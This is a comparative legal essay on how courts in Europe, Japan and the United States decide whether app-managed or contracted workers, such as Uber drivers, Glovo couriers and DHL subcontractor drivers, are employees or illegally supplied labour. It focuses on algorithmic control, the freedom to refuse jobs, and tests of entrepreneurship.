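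In September 2020, when she was about six months pregnant, the Microsoft managers told her there was no budget to keep her. The last contractor dismissed her on the day she came back from maternity leave. She claimed reinstatement, back pay and €110,000 for the breach of her fundamental rights. The trial court declared the dismissal void but held only the contractor responsible. By then the contractor had ceased trading, so Microsoft was the only company from which she could collect anything.

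The Madrid appeal court referred the case to the EU Court of Justice. The Court held that a contractor can count as a temporary work agency under the 2008 directive on agency work even without a licence, since otherwise companies could escape the directive by not applying for one. The test is whether the contractor hired the worker to work under the client's direction and control. The contractor can approve her holidays and set her hours and still meet this test, because an agency does the same for the people it sends out. But a client that only checks finished work or gives general instructions is not directing and controlling her. The Court left the Madrid judges to apply the test to Microsoft. It declined to say what she could claim from Microsoft if the contractor had disappeared, because it considered the question hypothetical.

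A client that directs a contractor's workers owes them the same pay and conditions as its own staff. This remedy differs from the permanent job that Spanish law gives to unlawfully supplied workers, and Esteve-Segarra thinks it should now apply even when nobody meant to deceive. She expects trouble for Spain's "multi-service" companies, which supply labour for cleaning, reception and similar work without an agency's obligations.

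Her evidence includes a Madrid judgment of December 2024 on the engineering company Bosch. An IT consultant worked for a contractor that handled the simpler support requests, while Bosch's staff took the harder ones. Bosch's system sorted the requests by level and assigned them automatically. Bosch also supplied the equipment and checked each individual's hours. The court reasoned that a client may check a contracted service as a whole, but not the work of each person who provides it. It awarded the consultant Bosch's rate of pay and made Bosch choose between reinstating and compensating him. In September 2023, before the EU ruling, another section of the same court had found no unlawful supply of workers between the same two companies. That judgment dealt with the point in one paragraph, so the different outcomes are partly due to how closely the judges looked.

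The Supreme Court applied the EU reasoning to parcel drivers on 27 March 2026. DHL delivered from one logistics centre with its own staff and ten contractors. According to Ruiz's *Algorithmic management and illegal worker transfer*, the contractors' drivers collected their parcels each morning and a handheld device that DHL had already loaded with the addresses. They wore DHL uniforms marked "contractor" and followed the same procedure manual. The contractors supplied the vans and permits, managed their fleets, staff and holidays, and, unlike Santander Operaciones, were plainly real businesses.

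The court still found that the contractors had lost control of their drivers. Osborne Clarke's *Spanish Supreme Court rules that algorithmic management is a criterion* (2026) explains that the handheld device reported to DHL's central database, which tracked each driver's performance and also produced the invoices. Only DHL could see the parcel-tracking system, and a contractor had to ask DHL about its own drivers' routes. DHL received reports of delivery problems and dealt with them, while the contractor stepped in only occasionally. The judges treated the device as equivalent to GPS tracking, which they had already counted against the delivery platform Glovo. The contractors' personnel departments granted leave and imposed discipline, but this did not change the outcome because the EU ruling had settled that these functions don't prove who directs the work.

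DHL's defence was that it carried out quality control, as every customer may do with what it has paid for. The defence failed because DHL checked more than the result. It organised each driver's day, followed each delivery as it happened and decided what to do about problems while the driver was still on the road. This let DHL change what a driver did next, which a shipper who only counts late parcels at the end of the month cannot do. The quality-control argument comes up again in *Young v ByteDance*, a dispute about content moderators.

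Commentators differ on how far the ruling goes. Ruiz says the court considered it enough that the driver reported each delivery directly to DHL. That reading would be worrying for ordinary businesses, since a shop that hires a courier firm can often see where each parcel is. Osborne Clarke's account supports a narrower reading, in which the court weighed live data together with the addresses, instructions and handling of problems. The service also ran daily on a fixed timetable, which tied the drivers permanently into DHL's operation.

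Ruiz founded Routal, which sells route-planning software, so he has an interest in showing that clients can keep using such tools, but his advice is sensible. He says the client should agree on deliveries, time windows and service levels with the contractor, and the contractor should use the software to plan its own drivers' work. A court would still have to check that the contractor really does the planning. If its dispatcher approves DHL's routes every morning with one click, the drivers are as much under DHL's direction as before. Esteve-Segarra similarly warns that companies can easily change logos and visitors' badges without changing who runs the work.

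### Japan's rule against sham contracting

In 1986, Japan's labour ministry published standards for distinguishing contracting from worker dispatch, which it has since explained in questions and answers. Under its 2009 answers, an arrangement counts as dispatch if the client decides the order or method of the work or allocates jobs to individual workers. The client's instructions can be written, as when it sets out the content, sequence and method of the work in a detailed document that the contractor then follows.

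The Korean employers' federation was therefore too confident about Japan. A Japanese factory may show its production schedule to a contractor's manager, let him organise the work and ask him to deal with a defect, but it may not use the same system to tell each of the contractor's workers what to do next. The ministry does allow a client to give direct instructions in an emergency to protect people's safety.

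The ministry's answer about people who work alone poses a problem for delivery companies. Normally a contractor's site manager can also do some of the work himself. But if he is the only person on the site, the client's orders to him as manager are also orders to him as a worker, and the ministry treats the arrangement as sham contracting. A courier alone in a van using the client's app is in much the same position if no dispatcher at his own company stands between him and the client.

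### German riders who work for somebody else's contractor

In July 2025 the German food-delivery company Lieferando announced that it would cut about 2,000 riders' jobs and hand some deliveries to contractors. The German statute on agency work may cover such arrangements, since it applies when workers are integrated into the client's organisation and subject to its instructions. German courts, too, distinguish instructions about the result from instructions about how a person works. "Collect a pizza from this address and take it to that one" seems to concern the result, which gives the platform a defence.

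A 2013 judgment by the regional labour court of Baden-Württemberg shows how software can help such a defence. Two IT workers supported the carmaker Daimler through a contractor. Under the contract, Daimler was to order jobs through a ticket system, but its staff often bypassed it and told the two men directly what to do. The court held that the men were Daimler's employees. The problem was the informal requests rather than the tickets, which gives some support to what the Korean federation said about Germany.

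The Bosch system in Madrid also distributed tickets, yet the judges there counted it against the client. The difference lies partly in what else the client did and partly in who receives the ticket. A ticket sent to the contractor, which then chooses a technician, works like a purchase order. A delivery app typically offers an order to one particular rider, tracks him on a map and reassigns the order if he is slow. When a platform's app does all this for a contractor's riders, the contractor has little to do apart from hiring and paying them. The Federal Labour Court's 2020 ruling on microjobs would also make it hard to treat such a system as merely providing information, since the company in that case exercised control largely through how it awarded jobs.

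Lawmakers can avoid deciding whether a message is information or an order by banning subcontracting. Since 2021 Germany has required meat companies to use their own employees for slaughtering and cutting, and the food workers' union NGG wants the same rule for delivery. The EU's milder Platform Work Directive requires member states to give people who work for a platform through an intermediary the same protection as those the platform engages directly. Member states must also set up suitable mechanisms, which may include making both the platform and the intermediary liable. They had until 2 December 2026 to pass the necessary laws.

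### Two employers at once in the United States

American law can treat both the contractor and the client as employers. Under the National Labor Relations Act, a joint employer must bargain with the workers' union. People have long argued over whether indirect control counts. In *Browning-Ferris* (2015), the owner of a recycling plant controlled the speed of the conveyor belts at which a contractor's staff sorted waste. The National Labor Relations Board decided that indirect control could make the owner a joint employer. In 2018 a federal appeals court agreed that indirect control could count, but it sent the case back because the Board hadn't separated control over the workers' conditions from the ordinary terms of a contract between two companies.

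The Board's 2020 rule narrowed joint employment by requiring "substantial direct and immediate control". A 2023 rule would have let indirect control suffice, but a federal judge in Texas struck it down in March 2024, so the 2020 rule stayed in place. That rule also distinguishes information from orders. A client does not supervise a contractor's workers by giving them limited, routine instructions about what to do, where and when, but it does if it tells them how to do the work. It directs them if it actually assigns particular people their individual schedules, positions and tasks.

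Amazon's use of delivery contractors raises the question of whether software gives another company's workers information or orders. Eighty-four drivers in Palmdale, California, joined the Teamsters union in 2023. They worked for a contractor, Battle-Tested Strategies, but delivered Amazon's parcels on routes that Amazon's software planned and an app displayed. Amazon said they were not its employees. In 2024, a regional office of the National Labor Relations Board issued a complaint alleging that Amazon was a joint employer.

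Amazon could argue under the 2020 rule that a route consists only of places and times. The union could answer that 180 stops in a set order, each with an expected time, leave drivers little choice in how they do the job. The rule's wording on direction may matter more than either argument. If the contractor's dispatcher chooses who drives each route, Amazon has planned the work but not assigned it to particular drivers. Amazon comes much closer to assigning individual tasks if its software matches named drivers to routes.

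Olías (2026) reports in *Tu paquete de Amazon no lo reparte Amazon* that New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, supports legislation against Amazon's use of couriers employed by other companies, and that such couriers also deliver Amazon's parcels in Spain. The DHL judgment is the obvious starting point for Spanish courts, but how it applies depends on who plans the routes and who deals with problems at each contractor.

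### Five facts that turn information into an order

The same handheld device can carry either information or orders, so the hardware decides nothing. Courts and officials in these countries look at similar facts, although they weigh them differently. A parcel company that uses contractors could find itself on either side of each of them:

| Fact | Closer to information | Closer to an order |
|---|---|---|
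| Sequence | The contractor receives the day's parcels and plans the stops | The client's app releases one stop at a time |
| Method | The client says the parcel must arrive dry and undamaged | The client's manual tells the driver how to knock, scan and photograph |
| Timing | The client agrees a delivery window with the contractor | The client's app times each stop and reports the driver who is late |
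| Discretion | The driver can ignore the suggested route | Leaving the route brings a message or a lower score |
| Exceptions | The contractor decides what to do when nobody is at home | The client's control room decides |

The sequence of tasks is the easiest fact to prove, because the system records it. By itself it is weak evidence of control, since the work sometimes dictates the sequence. Even a truly independent contractor has to move ladles of molten steel when the furnace is ready. Timing is weak evidence for the same reason. Both are stronger evidence when the client could have left them to the contractor, as with parcels, which a driver can deliver in many different sequences.

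A prescribed method is stronger evidence of control, because a customer who cares only about the result has little reason to prescribe one. But safety rules apply to everybody on a site, whoever employs them, and a contractor whose workers must wear helmets hasn't lost control of them. The EU judges' distinction between general instructions and real direction allows for such rules. The lack of a prescribed method can also mislead when the job is simple. The Hyundai drivers had no manual, but parking cars takes little instruction, so its absence was weak evidence about who was in charge.

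A worker's discretion matters only if he can use it without being penalized. The POSCO packers had real discretion because they could adjust their workload. A driver has less discretion if his app calls its route "recommended" but lowers his score each time he departs from it, and the client sees the scores. The contractor's discretion also matters and needs separate evidence, such as a supervisor who changes the plan or moves people between jobs.

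Who handles exceptions is probably the best evidence of who directs the workers. A routine day needs few commands, so it can look the same whether the client or the contractor is in charge. But when a van breaks down or a customer refuses a parcel, someone has to decide what the driver does next, and at DHL that was usually DHL rather than the contractor. Records of such incidents also give a court something more concrete to examine than a contract's assurances that the contractor is independent.

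Automation will make it harder to show that the client intervened. If the client's software reroutes drivers around a breakdown by itself, the client may say that nobody at its offices intervened. The decision is still the client's, and the contractor had no part in it. A court that looked only for telephone calls from the client's staff would miss this more complete form of direction.

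## Freedom to refuse, and the penalties that limit it

A crane driver at POSCO couldn't leave the next coil for someone else, but an Uber driver can turn down a ride or switch off his phone and stop working. This freedom is the best argument app companies have that they don't direct and control their workers. They can argue that an order is something a person has to obey, so if he may decline every job, the company only makes him offers, and he enters a new agreement each time he accepts one. In the same way, a wedding photographer who chooses her bookings has no boss, however exact the couple's instructions.

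A courier can often stay at home every wet Saturday and keep the work, while a shop assistant who did so would lose her job. Refusals can also raise pay. In the microjobs case, Germany's Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) recorded that the fee for a job rose the longer it went unclaimed in the app.

Uber made this argument in its appeal to France's highest court, the Cour de cassation. According to the reporting judge's 2020 summary for the court, Uber said the lower court should have asked whether the contract obliged the driver to work for the platform or to hold himself at its disposal. The argument had once succeeded in Britain, where the Court of Appeal in 2004 rejected a race discrimination claim by a minicab driver who paid a firm a weekly fee for access to its dispatch system. He could work or not "at his own whim or fancy", and the judges thought that was enough to defeat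 his claim.

### After the driver accepts

Courts that reject the argument usually consider a worker's status during a job separately from the time between jobs. A fruit picker who comes to the farm when he feels like it still works for the farmer while he is picking. In *Uber BV and others v Aslam and others* (2021), the UK Supreme Court adopted this reasoning from an earlier employment case. Casual waiters and building labourers may have no obligations to anyone between jobs, but that doesn't affect their status during a job. Lord Leggatt, who wrote the judgment, added the qualification that working only now and then may suggest that a person is independent while working too.

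The point about timing removes an obstacle to finding control but does not prove it. An electrician who has agreed to rewire a kitchen has to turn up and do it, but that does not make her the householder's employee. For there to be control, the company must also direct the work after the worker accepts it. According to the Bundesarbeitsgericht, an employer's instructions also cover the worker's motivation, unlike a customer's.

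Courts also look at what workers lose by refusing. A driver may be free to decline a ride but lose ten minutes' earnings, and a courier may be free to skip Friday evening but drop down the queue for next week's work. If the loss is large enough, the worker is not really free to refuse. Companies can fairly reply that a restaurant will eventually stop calling a freelance baker who always says no, and that this is not a punishment. Refusing work often means getting less of it later, so a court has to explain why a particular loss is a sanction.

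### Uber in London

Yaseen Aslam and James Farrar, two London drivers, claimed the minimum wage and paid holiday. To qualify, they only had to be "workers", a wider class in British law than employees. The statutes define a worker as somebody who undertakes to do work personally for another party that is not his client or customer. The dispute was therefore about whether the drivers worked for Uber or for their passengers.

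Uber relied on contracts that described the driver as an independent company providing transport, the passenger as his customer and Uber as his agent. In one clause the driver acknowledged that Uber did not direct or control him. Courts normally start from what the parties signed, but Lord Leggatt refused to, because Parliament had created these rights for people who cannot bargain over their terms. Uber's lawyers had written terms that few drivers read and none could change, so starting from them would have let Uber decide for itself whether the law applied. The statutes also void any term that excludes their protection, so the clause denying control had no effect. Written terms still count as evidence, and one of them later helped the drivers.

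Lord Leggatt then relied on five findings about how the work ran in practice. He called pay a matter "of major importance". Uber set the fare, which a driver could lower at his own expense but not raise. Uber also fixed its own commission (20% for these two men) and decided whether to refund a passenger who complained, generally out of the driver's money.

Uber dictated the other terms as well, both its own contract with the driver and the terms on which he carried passengers.

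Uber drivers could refuse rides, but Uber limited that freedom in two ways. A driver had ten seconds to accept a request, and the app showed him the passenger's rating but not the destination, so he couldn't refuse a ride because of where it went. Uber also tracked how many requests he accepted. If his rate fell below a set level, which was 80% according to evidence at the tribunal, he received a series of increasingly stern warnings. If he still declined three requests in a row, the app logged him out for ten minutes. Uber said that refusals delayed passengers. Lord Leggatt didn't doubt this, but he thought the system was still a form of control even if Uber had a commercial reason for it.

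Uber also controlled how drivers did the work. It approved only certain models of car. The app gave directions, and a driver who ignored them risked a lower payment if the passenger complained. Drivers with at least 200 trips and an average rating below 4.4 went through a series of "quality interventions" and lost their accounts if they did not improve.

Uber restricted contact between drivers and passengers. Neither could see the other's telephone number, and drivers could contact a passenger after a trip only to return lost property. The app produced an "invoice" from driver to passenger that the passenger never saw.

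The findings on refusals and driving describe control in its ordinary sense. Those on fares, terms and customers mainly show that the drivers had no business of their own to run. Lord Leggatt combined them by asking how a driver could earn more, and in practice he saw no way except working longer hours while meeting Uber's standards. He contrasted Uber with hotel booking websites, where hotels set their own prices, offer different rooms and can deal with a guest directly the next time.

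The judges also had to decide when the drivers were working. Uber said only while they had a passenger, and the tribunal had said whenever they were logged in, within their licensed area and willing to take rides. The freedom to refuse is strongest while drivers are waiting, because they have not yet accepted a ride. British law requires an "irreducible minimum of obligation", some amount of work that the person must accept. Uber's material for new drivers described logging in as "going on duty", and its contract told drivers who did not want rides to log off. Uber said the automatic logout was meant to catch drivers who had left the app running by accident. Lord Leggatt asked why, if so, the app then shut the driver out for ten minutes. The tribunal could reasonably treat the lockout as a penalty for breaking a duty to accept a minimum amount of work.

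This reasoning can be used to tell a sanction from an ordinary loss of business. A logout that only removed absent drivers would have had an innocent purpose. But the ten-minute exclusion did not help the passenger, who already had another driver, and it cost the excluded driver money. Uber also called it a "penalty" in an internal document.

Freedom to work for rivals could still affect pay for waiting time. It is hard to say that a driver is at Uber's disposal if he has two apps open and takes whichever ride comes first. The judges treated this as a question of fact, and in 2016 the tribunal had heard no evidence of a competing app in London that drivers could really use at the same time. The Paris court of appeal took a similar approach in December 2024. According to the law firm alliance L&E Global, it held that connection time could be working time if the app's demands left the driver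 unable to attend to his own affairs.

Uber said on the day of the judgment that the ruling concerned a small group of drivers who had used the app in 2016. The law firm briefing *Landmark ruling for gig economy*, by Stevens & Bolton, reports that Uber claimed drivers now saw the price and destination of each trip. A similar argument succeeded in France four years later.

### Steering without orders: 2,978 small jobs

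The German microjobs company never locked workers out for refusing work. It had no acceptance rate and did not lower the rank of workers who stopped taking jobs for a while. The man who sued it had cancelled 17 jobs after accepting them, and the company said he lost only the pay for those jobs. So he can't have won because of a penalty for refusal.

He had worked about 20 hours a week, mostly checking goods at petrol stations, and earned €1,749.34 a month on average, though the parties disputed whether his earnings included VAT. Over eleven months he did 2,978 jobs. The Bundesarbeitsgericht put that at about 12.5 for each day of a five-day week, which works out at three an hour and roughly €6.50 each. In April 2018, after a disagreement, the managing director emailed him that he would get no more jobs and that the company would delete his account.

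Two lower courts found him self-employed because he could decide freely whether to accept work. The Federal Labour Court thought they had considered only half of the arrangement. Once he accepted a job, the app prescribed each step, and he usually had two hours to finish. He could choose little beyond the order of the questions and whether to take the photographs before or after asking them. The contract let him send his own staff, but the rules on user accounts made that impossible in practice.

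The judges then explained how an app can lead someone to keep accepting jobs when nobody orders him to:

1. The company split its customers' orders into tiny jobs, one for each product at each shop. A single job, perhaps 30 kilometres away, was not worth the drive.
2. A worker could earn a reasonable hourly rate only by combining several jobs into one route.
3. His level determined how many jobs he could hold at the same time. At level 15, which he had reached, he could hold fifteen.
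4. He rose through the levels by collecting experience points, which the company credited for completed jobs.
5. Good combinations of jobs came and went, so it paid to check the app constantly.

The company's managing director had called the levels the "gamification part of the app". In the judges' view, the company used people's instinct for play to get them to work regularly. The two-hour limit also slowed workers' progress through the levels, because they could accept only as many jobs as they could finish in that time. The system distributed work automatically among trained people who kept themselves available, and let the company plan with the kind of certainty that employers get from their own staff.

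One could fairly object that loyalty schemes offer similar rewards without controlling anybody, as when a wholesaler gives regular buyers better terms or an airline gives them free flights. The judges anticipated part of this objection. They accepted that a company doesn't become an employer because the same people keep taking its jobs, and that a long relationship by itself creates only economic dependence. The company must have taken organisational measures that induce a person to accept work continually and to do it himself, within a set time and to precise instructions. An airline's passenger has no instructions to follow. The court probably wouldn't have found employment from the levels alone, or from detailed steps given to a man who took one job a month.

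Kiel, who presided over the case, describes the app's design as an essential element of the finding. This makes compliance difficult for companies in practice, because the same feature can be harmless in one app and decisive in another. For example, a system of levels steers nobody if the levels only unlock badges, but it steers almost everyone who depends on the work if they determine whether it pays at all.

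The man won employee status but got less than he wanted. The 2018 email did not end his employment, because German law requires a signed paper notice. However, the company had included a precautionary dismissal in a court document in June 2019, which validly ended his employment on 31 July 2019. The judges held that he was owed pay for April to June 2018, based on 20 hours a week, and sent the case back for the lower court to calculate the amount.

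### Scores and tracking at Glovo

A Madrid courier for the delivery company Glovo had more freedom to refuse than Uber's drivers in London. The courts accepted that he chose his hours, picked his orders and could drop one halfway through without penalty, and that he did this eight times between July and October 2017 without lowering his score (Todolí Signes, 2020, *Notes on the Spanish Supreme Court Ruling*). Two courts held that he was self-employed, but in September 2020 the Spanish Supreme Court unanimously held that he was an employee.

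Glovo instead put pressure on couriers through their working hours. It scored each courier out of five, using customers' ratings, his efficiency on recent orders and his work at the busiest times, which the company called "diamond hours". He lost 0.3 points each time he was unavailable in a slot he had booked, unless he had a justified reason. Couriers with higher scores got first access to orders, so a courier who avoided Friday evenings had a lower score and got less work on other days. The judges considered this equivalent to losing employment and pay. Couriers competed for the best slots, and because Glovo guaranteed no minimum number of orders, they had reason to be available for as long as they could.

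The Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia 805/2020* (2020) shows how fast a Glovo courier's score could change. On 18 October 2017 the courier had 4.8 points out of 5. He reported sick on each of the next three days, and on the third his score was 1. After two days back at work, with nine deliveries on each, it was 5. The illness may not have caused the fall, because Glovo had a procedure for excusing absences and had confirmed that it was cancelling his slots. He fell ill again at the end of that week, made no more deliveries for Glovo, and sued, claiming he had been dismissed.

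The judges also counted satellite tracking as evidence of employment, although the courier chose his own routes. According to teaching notes from the Madrid university UC3M, they reasoned that recording his position and the kilometres he rode let the company check his work as it happened. This is weaker evidence than the score, because Glovo needed the kilometres to calculate pay, which was based partly on distance, and customers want to know where their food is. Tracking shows control more clearly when the company acts on the data, as DHL did when it dealt with drivers' problems on the road.

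Todolí Signes thinks the Spanish court has almost given up control as a test. He reads its cases as holding that people who supply only their labour are always employees, whether or not anybody instructs them. Under that rule, the freedom to refuse would not matter. The Glovo judgment doesn't go so far, since the judges took care to show that the score restricted the courier's choice of hours. They also described Glovo's power to punish various kinds of conduct as a sign of an employer's authority. A decree in Spain's official gazette, the BOE (2021), then wrote the ruling's criteria into statute. It presumes employment in delivery work if the company uses algorithmic management on a digital platform to organise, direct and control the service.

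### France, 2018 to 2025

French judges have applied the same definition of subordination to three similar jobs and reached two different results. In the 2018 Take Eat Easy case, the penalty was explicit, since a courier who refused a delivery during a booked shift received a strike.

The next case was Uber's. The lawyer Sara Bellahouel (2019) notes that Paris judges had been reluctant to treat such drivers as employees until January 2019, when the court of appeal found enough signs of subordination. The Cour de cassation, the highest court, upheld that decision in *Arrêt n°374 du 4 mars 2020* (2020). Uber argued that drivers chose when to connect. Soulier Avocats' *Uber les chauffeurs sont des salariés selon la Cour de cassation* explains that this argument failed because a driver who connects joins a service that the company has organised. According to Insurance Journal's *French Court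 Deals Blow to Uber by Giving Drivers Employee Status* (2020), the judges stressed that the driver could not build up his own clientele or set his own prices. Deputies who later proposed a bill in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, add two more signs of subordination from the ruling, his lack of choice over the route and Uber's power to disconnect his account.

Under the *Société Générale* ruling, joining an organised service counts as evidence of subordination only if the employer alone sets the conditions of the work. The Cour de cassation (2022) quashed the ruling against another ride company, Voxtur, which had relied on this limit.

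Eurofound's *France highest court rules that Uber drivers are independent contractors* (2025) records that on 9 July 2025 the same court repeated its established definition and upheld a January 2024 Paris ruling in Uber's favour. By then Uber showed drivers the fare in advance and let them choose their route. It could still disconnect a driver after three refusals, but the driver was free to reconnect. Drivers could also have their own customers.

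A 2019 transport act requires platforms to show drivers the distance and a guaranteed minimum price in advance, and prohibits platforms from penalising drivers for refusing a ride.

Showing the fare makes a refusal better informed and removes what Lord Leggatt had described as control through information, but it can't by itself settle whether the driver is directed and controlled. A day labourer who knows the wage and the site before accepting a job is still the builder's employee once he starts work.

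Permission to have other customers matters less than it might seem. If drivers can't stay in touch with passengers they meet through the app, they have to find customers elsewhere. Doing so shows that a driver has a business, but it doesn't show that he is free from Uber's control during an Uber ride. Choice of route concerns the ride, but being free to choose his route did not help a courier at Glovo or Take Eat Easy.

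Drivers' ability to reconnect probably mattered most. French subordination has three parts, and one is the power to punish. The strikes showed that power in 2018, and Uber's power to disconnect drivers helped to show it in 2020. If a driver can refuse three rides and log back in when he likes, disconnection works as a check that he is still at the wheel rather than as a punishment. Uber had claimed that purpose in London without success. The displayed fare also gives him a reason to use his freedom to refuse. DLA Piper also singles out reconnection and the new way of setting fares as compatible with self-employment.

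The French ruling depends heavily on what the drivers managed to prove. The highest court doesn't hear evidence, but checks whether the appeal court's findings support its conclusion. In 2020 it approved findings in the driver's favour, and in 2025 it approved findings against the drivers. A driver who could show that the app sent worse rides to people who often refused rides would have a stronger case. Between the two rulings the definition stayed the same and the app changed, which suggests a smaller shift than the law firm CMS describes. Its commentary, *Uber n'est pas un employeur*, says the employment judges changed sides. DLA Piper expects the presumption of employment in the EU's Platform Work Directive to put the 2025 result under pressure.

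### A courier who refused half his offers

*Matter of Vega (Postmates Inc.—Commissioner of Labor)*, decided by the New York Court of Appeals in 2020, is an almost pure test of the argument from freedom to refuse. Luis Vega delivered for Postmates on foot in New York for less than a week in June 2015. He logged in twelve times, for about three and a quarter hours each time, and rejected or ignored about half of the jobs he was offered, without penalty. Postmates blocked him because customers complained that their orders had not arrived. He then claimed unemployment benefit, which depends on having been an employee.

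An administrative judge found that he was independent, the state's appeal board disagreed, and a lower appellate court reversed the board. According to the New York Appellate Digest, that court stressed that couriers could accept, reject or ignore requests "without penalty". In March 2020 the state's highest court restored the board's decision by five votes to two.

Chief Judge DiFiore's majority opinion does not rely on any penalty for refusing jobs. Postmates decided which couriers saw which jobs, and revealed the destination only after a courier accepted. It set the delivery fee and the courier's 80% share, tracked him in real time, found a replacement if he dropped out, and bore the loss if a customer didn't pay. Customers could not ask for a particular courier. In her view, couriers chose their hours and routes but did not control the significant parts of the work. In a similar case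 in 1986, the court had treated a courier as an employee even though he phoned a dispatcher only when he wanted work and took only the jobs he liked. DiFiore thought that replacing the telephone with an app made no difference.

Judge Wilson, dissenting, objected that by this standard almost any company controls almost any contractor. A homeowner tells a builder what size of house to build and expects him to follow the building code. Postmates would have dropped a courier who delivered food in an absurdly unsuitable way, whether or not he was an employee. Wilson counted more than twenty factors in the parties' arguments, each supported by some earlier ruling, but found no rule for weighing them. The same court had held that real estate agents, siding salesmen and yoga instructors were independent, partly because they could choose their own hours and work for competitors, as Vega could.

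The dissent is right that the majority never explains why it gave the freedom to refuse so little weight. Several of the majority's findings, such as who chases unpaid bills, have little bearing on who directs a courier. But Wilson's comparison with a builder is weak, because a builder knows what the house is and what it will pay before he signs, while Vega had to accept a delivery before he learned where it went. He could then drop it, but because he couldn't compare jobs, his freedom to refuse was of little use for finding better work.

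The ruling is also limited as a precedent because the judges asked only whether "substantial evidence" supported the board's decision, a standard that in New York can require less than a balance of probabilities. They might well have upheld the opposite decision, that Vega was independent. Wilson doubted that one test should decide both a courier's unemployment benefit and the company's liability when the courier, riding an electric bicycle, hits a pedestrian. He thought the legislature should settle the matter.

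### How the courts weighed each feature

The freedom to refuse mattered most to the French judges in 2025, when little limited it, and least in New York. The courts in London, Erfurt and Madrid accepted that it existed but found something that limited it, which was a lockout in London, a system of levels in Erfurt and a score in Madrid. The comparison is rough because the British drivers needed only "worker" status, while the German and Spanish claimants had to be employees. A dash marks a feature that had no real part in a court's main reasoning.

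| Feature | Uber, UK (2021) | Microjobs, Germany (2020) | Glovo, Spain (2020) | France (2018, 2020, 2025) | Postmates, New York (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice of hours | No obstacle while the driver is working | Undercut by the levels | Undercut by the score | No obstacle in 2018 and 2020; against employment in 2025 | Outweighed |
| Refusing jobs | Ten-minute lockout was a penalty | No penalty, but the pay made steady acceptance necessary | No penalty; outweighed | Strikes were a sanction in 2018; free reconnection pointed to independence in 2025 | No penalty; outweighed |
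| Ratings, scores or levels | Strong sign of control | Decisive, together with detailed instructions | Strong sign of control | – | – |
| Location tracking | – | – | Sign of control | Sign of control in 2018 | Sign of control |
| Company sets the price | "Of major importance" | – | Sign of employment | Sign of employment in 2020; new fare system acceptable in 2025 | Sign of control |
| Job details before acceptance | Hidden destination was a form of control | – | – | Fare and distance shown in 2025, which pointed to independence | Hidden destination was a form of control |
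| Choice of route | Limited, since the driver bore the risk of complaints | – | Free; outweighed | Free in 2018, but outweighed; restricted in 2020; free in 2025, which pointed to independence | Free; outweighed |

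## Control compared with running one's own business

Some factors that influenced these courts, such as who sets the fare, have little to do with who directs the driving. Judges consider them because they also ask whether the worker has a business of his own, and a person can have one while taking orders all day. A vision mixer in a television studio uses the studio's equipment and switches between cameras on the director's command. In *Hall v Lorimer* (1993), the English Court of Appeal nevertheless held that a freelance vision mixer was self-employed. He worked for more than twenty companies, usually a day at a time, and had to find the bookings and chase payment himself.

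Courts recognise a business by a few signs, though a contract can imitate most of them:

- Other clients. A business can lose one customer and carry on. Permission to look for others proves less than having them.
- Investment. The worker spends money in order to earn more, as a removal man does when he buys a second van. A car that every driver needs before he can join the app is closer to an entry fee.
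- Risk of loss. A bad decision or an unpaid bill can leave the worker out of pocket. A slow evening is weaker evidence, because employees on piece rates have those too.
- Power over prices. A worker who can charge more for better work, or undercut a rival, gains from his own judgement as well as from longer hours.
- A real right to send a substitute. The worker sells a finished delivery and may pay somebody else to make it.

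### Uber in Amsterdam, 2021 to 2026

The trade union FNV sued Uber to make it apply the collective agreement for Dutch taxi drivers, which would bind Uber only if its drivers were employees. Under Dutch law an employee works "in the service of" somebody else, which requires a relationship of authority. The lawyer Seghrouchni (2021) describes in *Het arbeidsrechtelijk lot van de Uberchauffeur* how three Amsterdam judges found in September 2021 that Uber had a "modern relationship of authority" with its drivers. They reasoned that companies now often exercise authority indirectly and digitally.

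Uber's algorithm assigned rides according to Uber's priorities. Drivers who averaged at least 4.85 stars, cancelled no more than 4% of the rides they had accepted and collected enough points could reach the Diamond rank, which put them at the front of the digital queue at Schiphol airport. Drivers who averaged less than 4.5 could lose their accounts. The judges found that the algorithm was a financial incentive and also had a disciplining and instructing effect. Drivers could refuse some rides, choose their hours and use rival apps at the same time, but this didn't change the result. The judges ordered Uber to apply the agreement and pay FNV €50,000. Seghrouchni agreed with them that authority is no different when a company exercises it through an algorithm it built and controls.

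In March 2023, in a case about the delivery company Deliveroo, the Dutch Supreme Court (Hoge Raad) listed nine circumstances for judges to weigh when deciding whether a worker is an employee. Eight describe the relationship between worker and company, including how the parties set the hours and pay, whether the worker has to do the job in person, and whether the worker bears commercial risk. The ninth is whether the worker behaves, or can behave, as an entrepreneur more generally, for instance by building a reputation, finding customers and working for several clients.

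That ninth circumstance decided Uber's appeal. A group of drivers had joined the case on Uber's side, and FNV did not dispute that they were entrepreneurs. In October 2023 the Amsterdam appeal court found that the other eight circumstances, taken together, pointed to employment. If entrepreneurship could outweigh them, some drivers would be employees and others would not, although all did exactly the same work for Uber. The judges called this very undesirable. They thought they might avoid it by counting only entrepreneurship within the relationship with Uber, such as a share in its profits and losses, and ignoring a driver's other clients. But the 2023 list expressly mentioned the number of clients, so they referred the question to the Supreme Court.

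The Hoge Raad (2025) rejected this solution. Its Advocate General, Ruth de Bock, had advised the judges to consider personal entrepreneurship only if the other circumstances gave no clear answer, according to *Ruling in FNV Uber case important for freelancers and clients*, a blog post by the staffing company HeadFirst. The judges held that the nine circumstances have no order of importance and that a worker's dealings outside the relationship count. They accepted that, as a result, two people doing the same work for the same company may differ in status.

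On 27 January 2026 the appeal court overturned the 2021 ruling and held that six drivers who had joined the appeal were self-employed, according to Insurance Journal's *Dutch Court Rules Uber Drivers Can Be Treated as Self-Employed* (2026). *Uber drivers are not automatically employees*, a briefing by the law firm act legal, explains that the court reached this conclusion because the drivers had invested heavily in their cars, chose their hours, concentrated on profitable rides, worked through several platforms, and bore the risks of liability and of becoming unable to work. They also operated in a market where self-employment was traditional.

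The ruling leaves the status of other drivers open. Eurofound's *Uber ruling* (2026) notes that some could still be employees if their circumstances differ. FNV had asked for a declaration about all drivers, but the court had too little information to say which drivers the declaration should cover.

### Two drivers, one app

One driver might take rides from Uber and two rivals, have regular customers who ring him for airport runs, and pay his brother to drive at weekends. Another might work sixty hours a week for Uber alone, in a car he rents. The same software offers both drivers rides and scores them in the same way, but only the first could leave Uber and still have a business. Employment law mainly protects people who depend on one company's terms, so treating the two drivers differently is defensible. Similarly, a newspaper may send a staff photographer and a freelance to the same football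 match but give sick pay only to the staff photographer.

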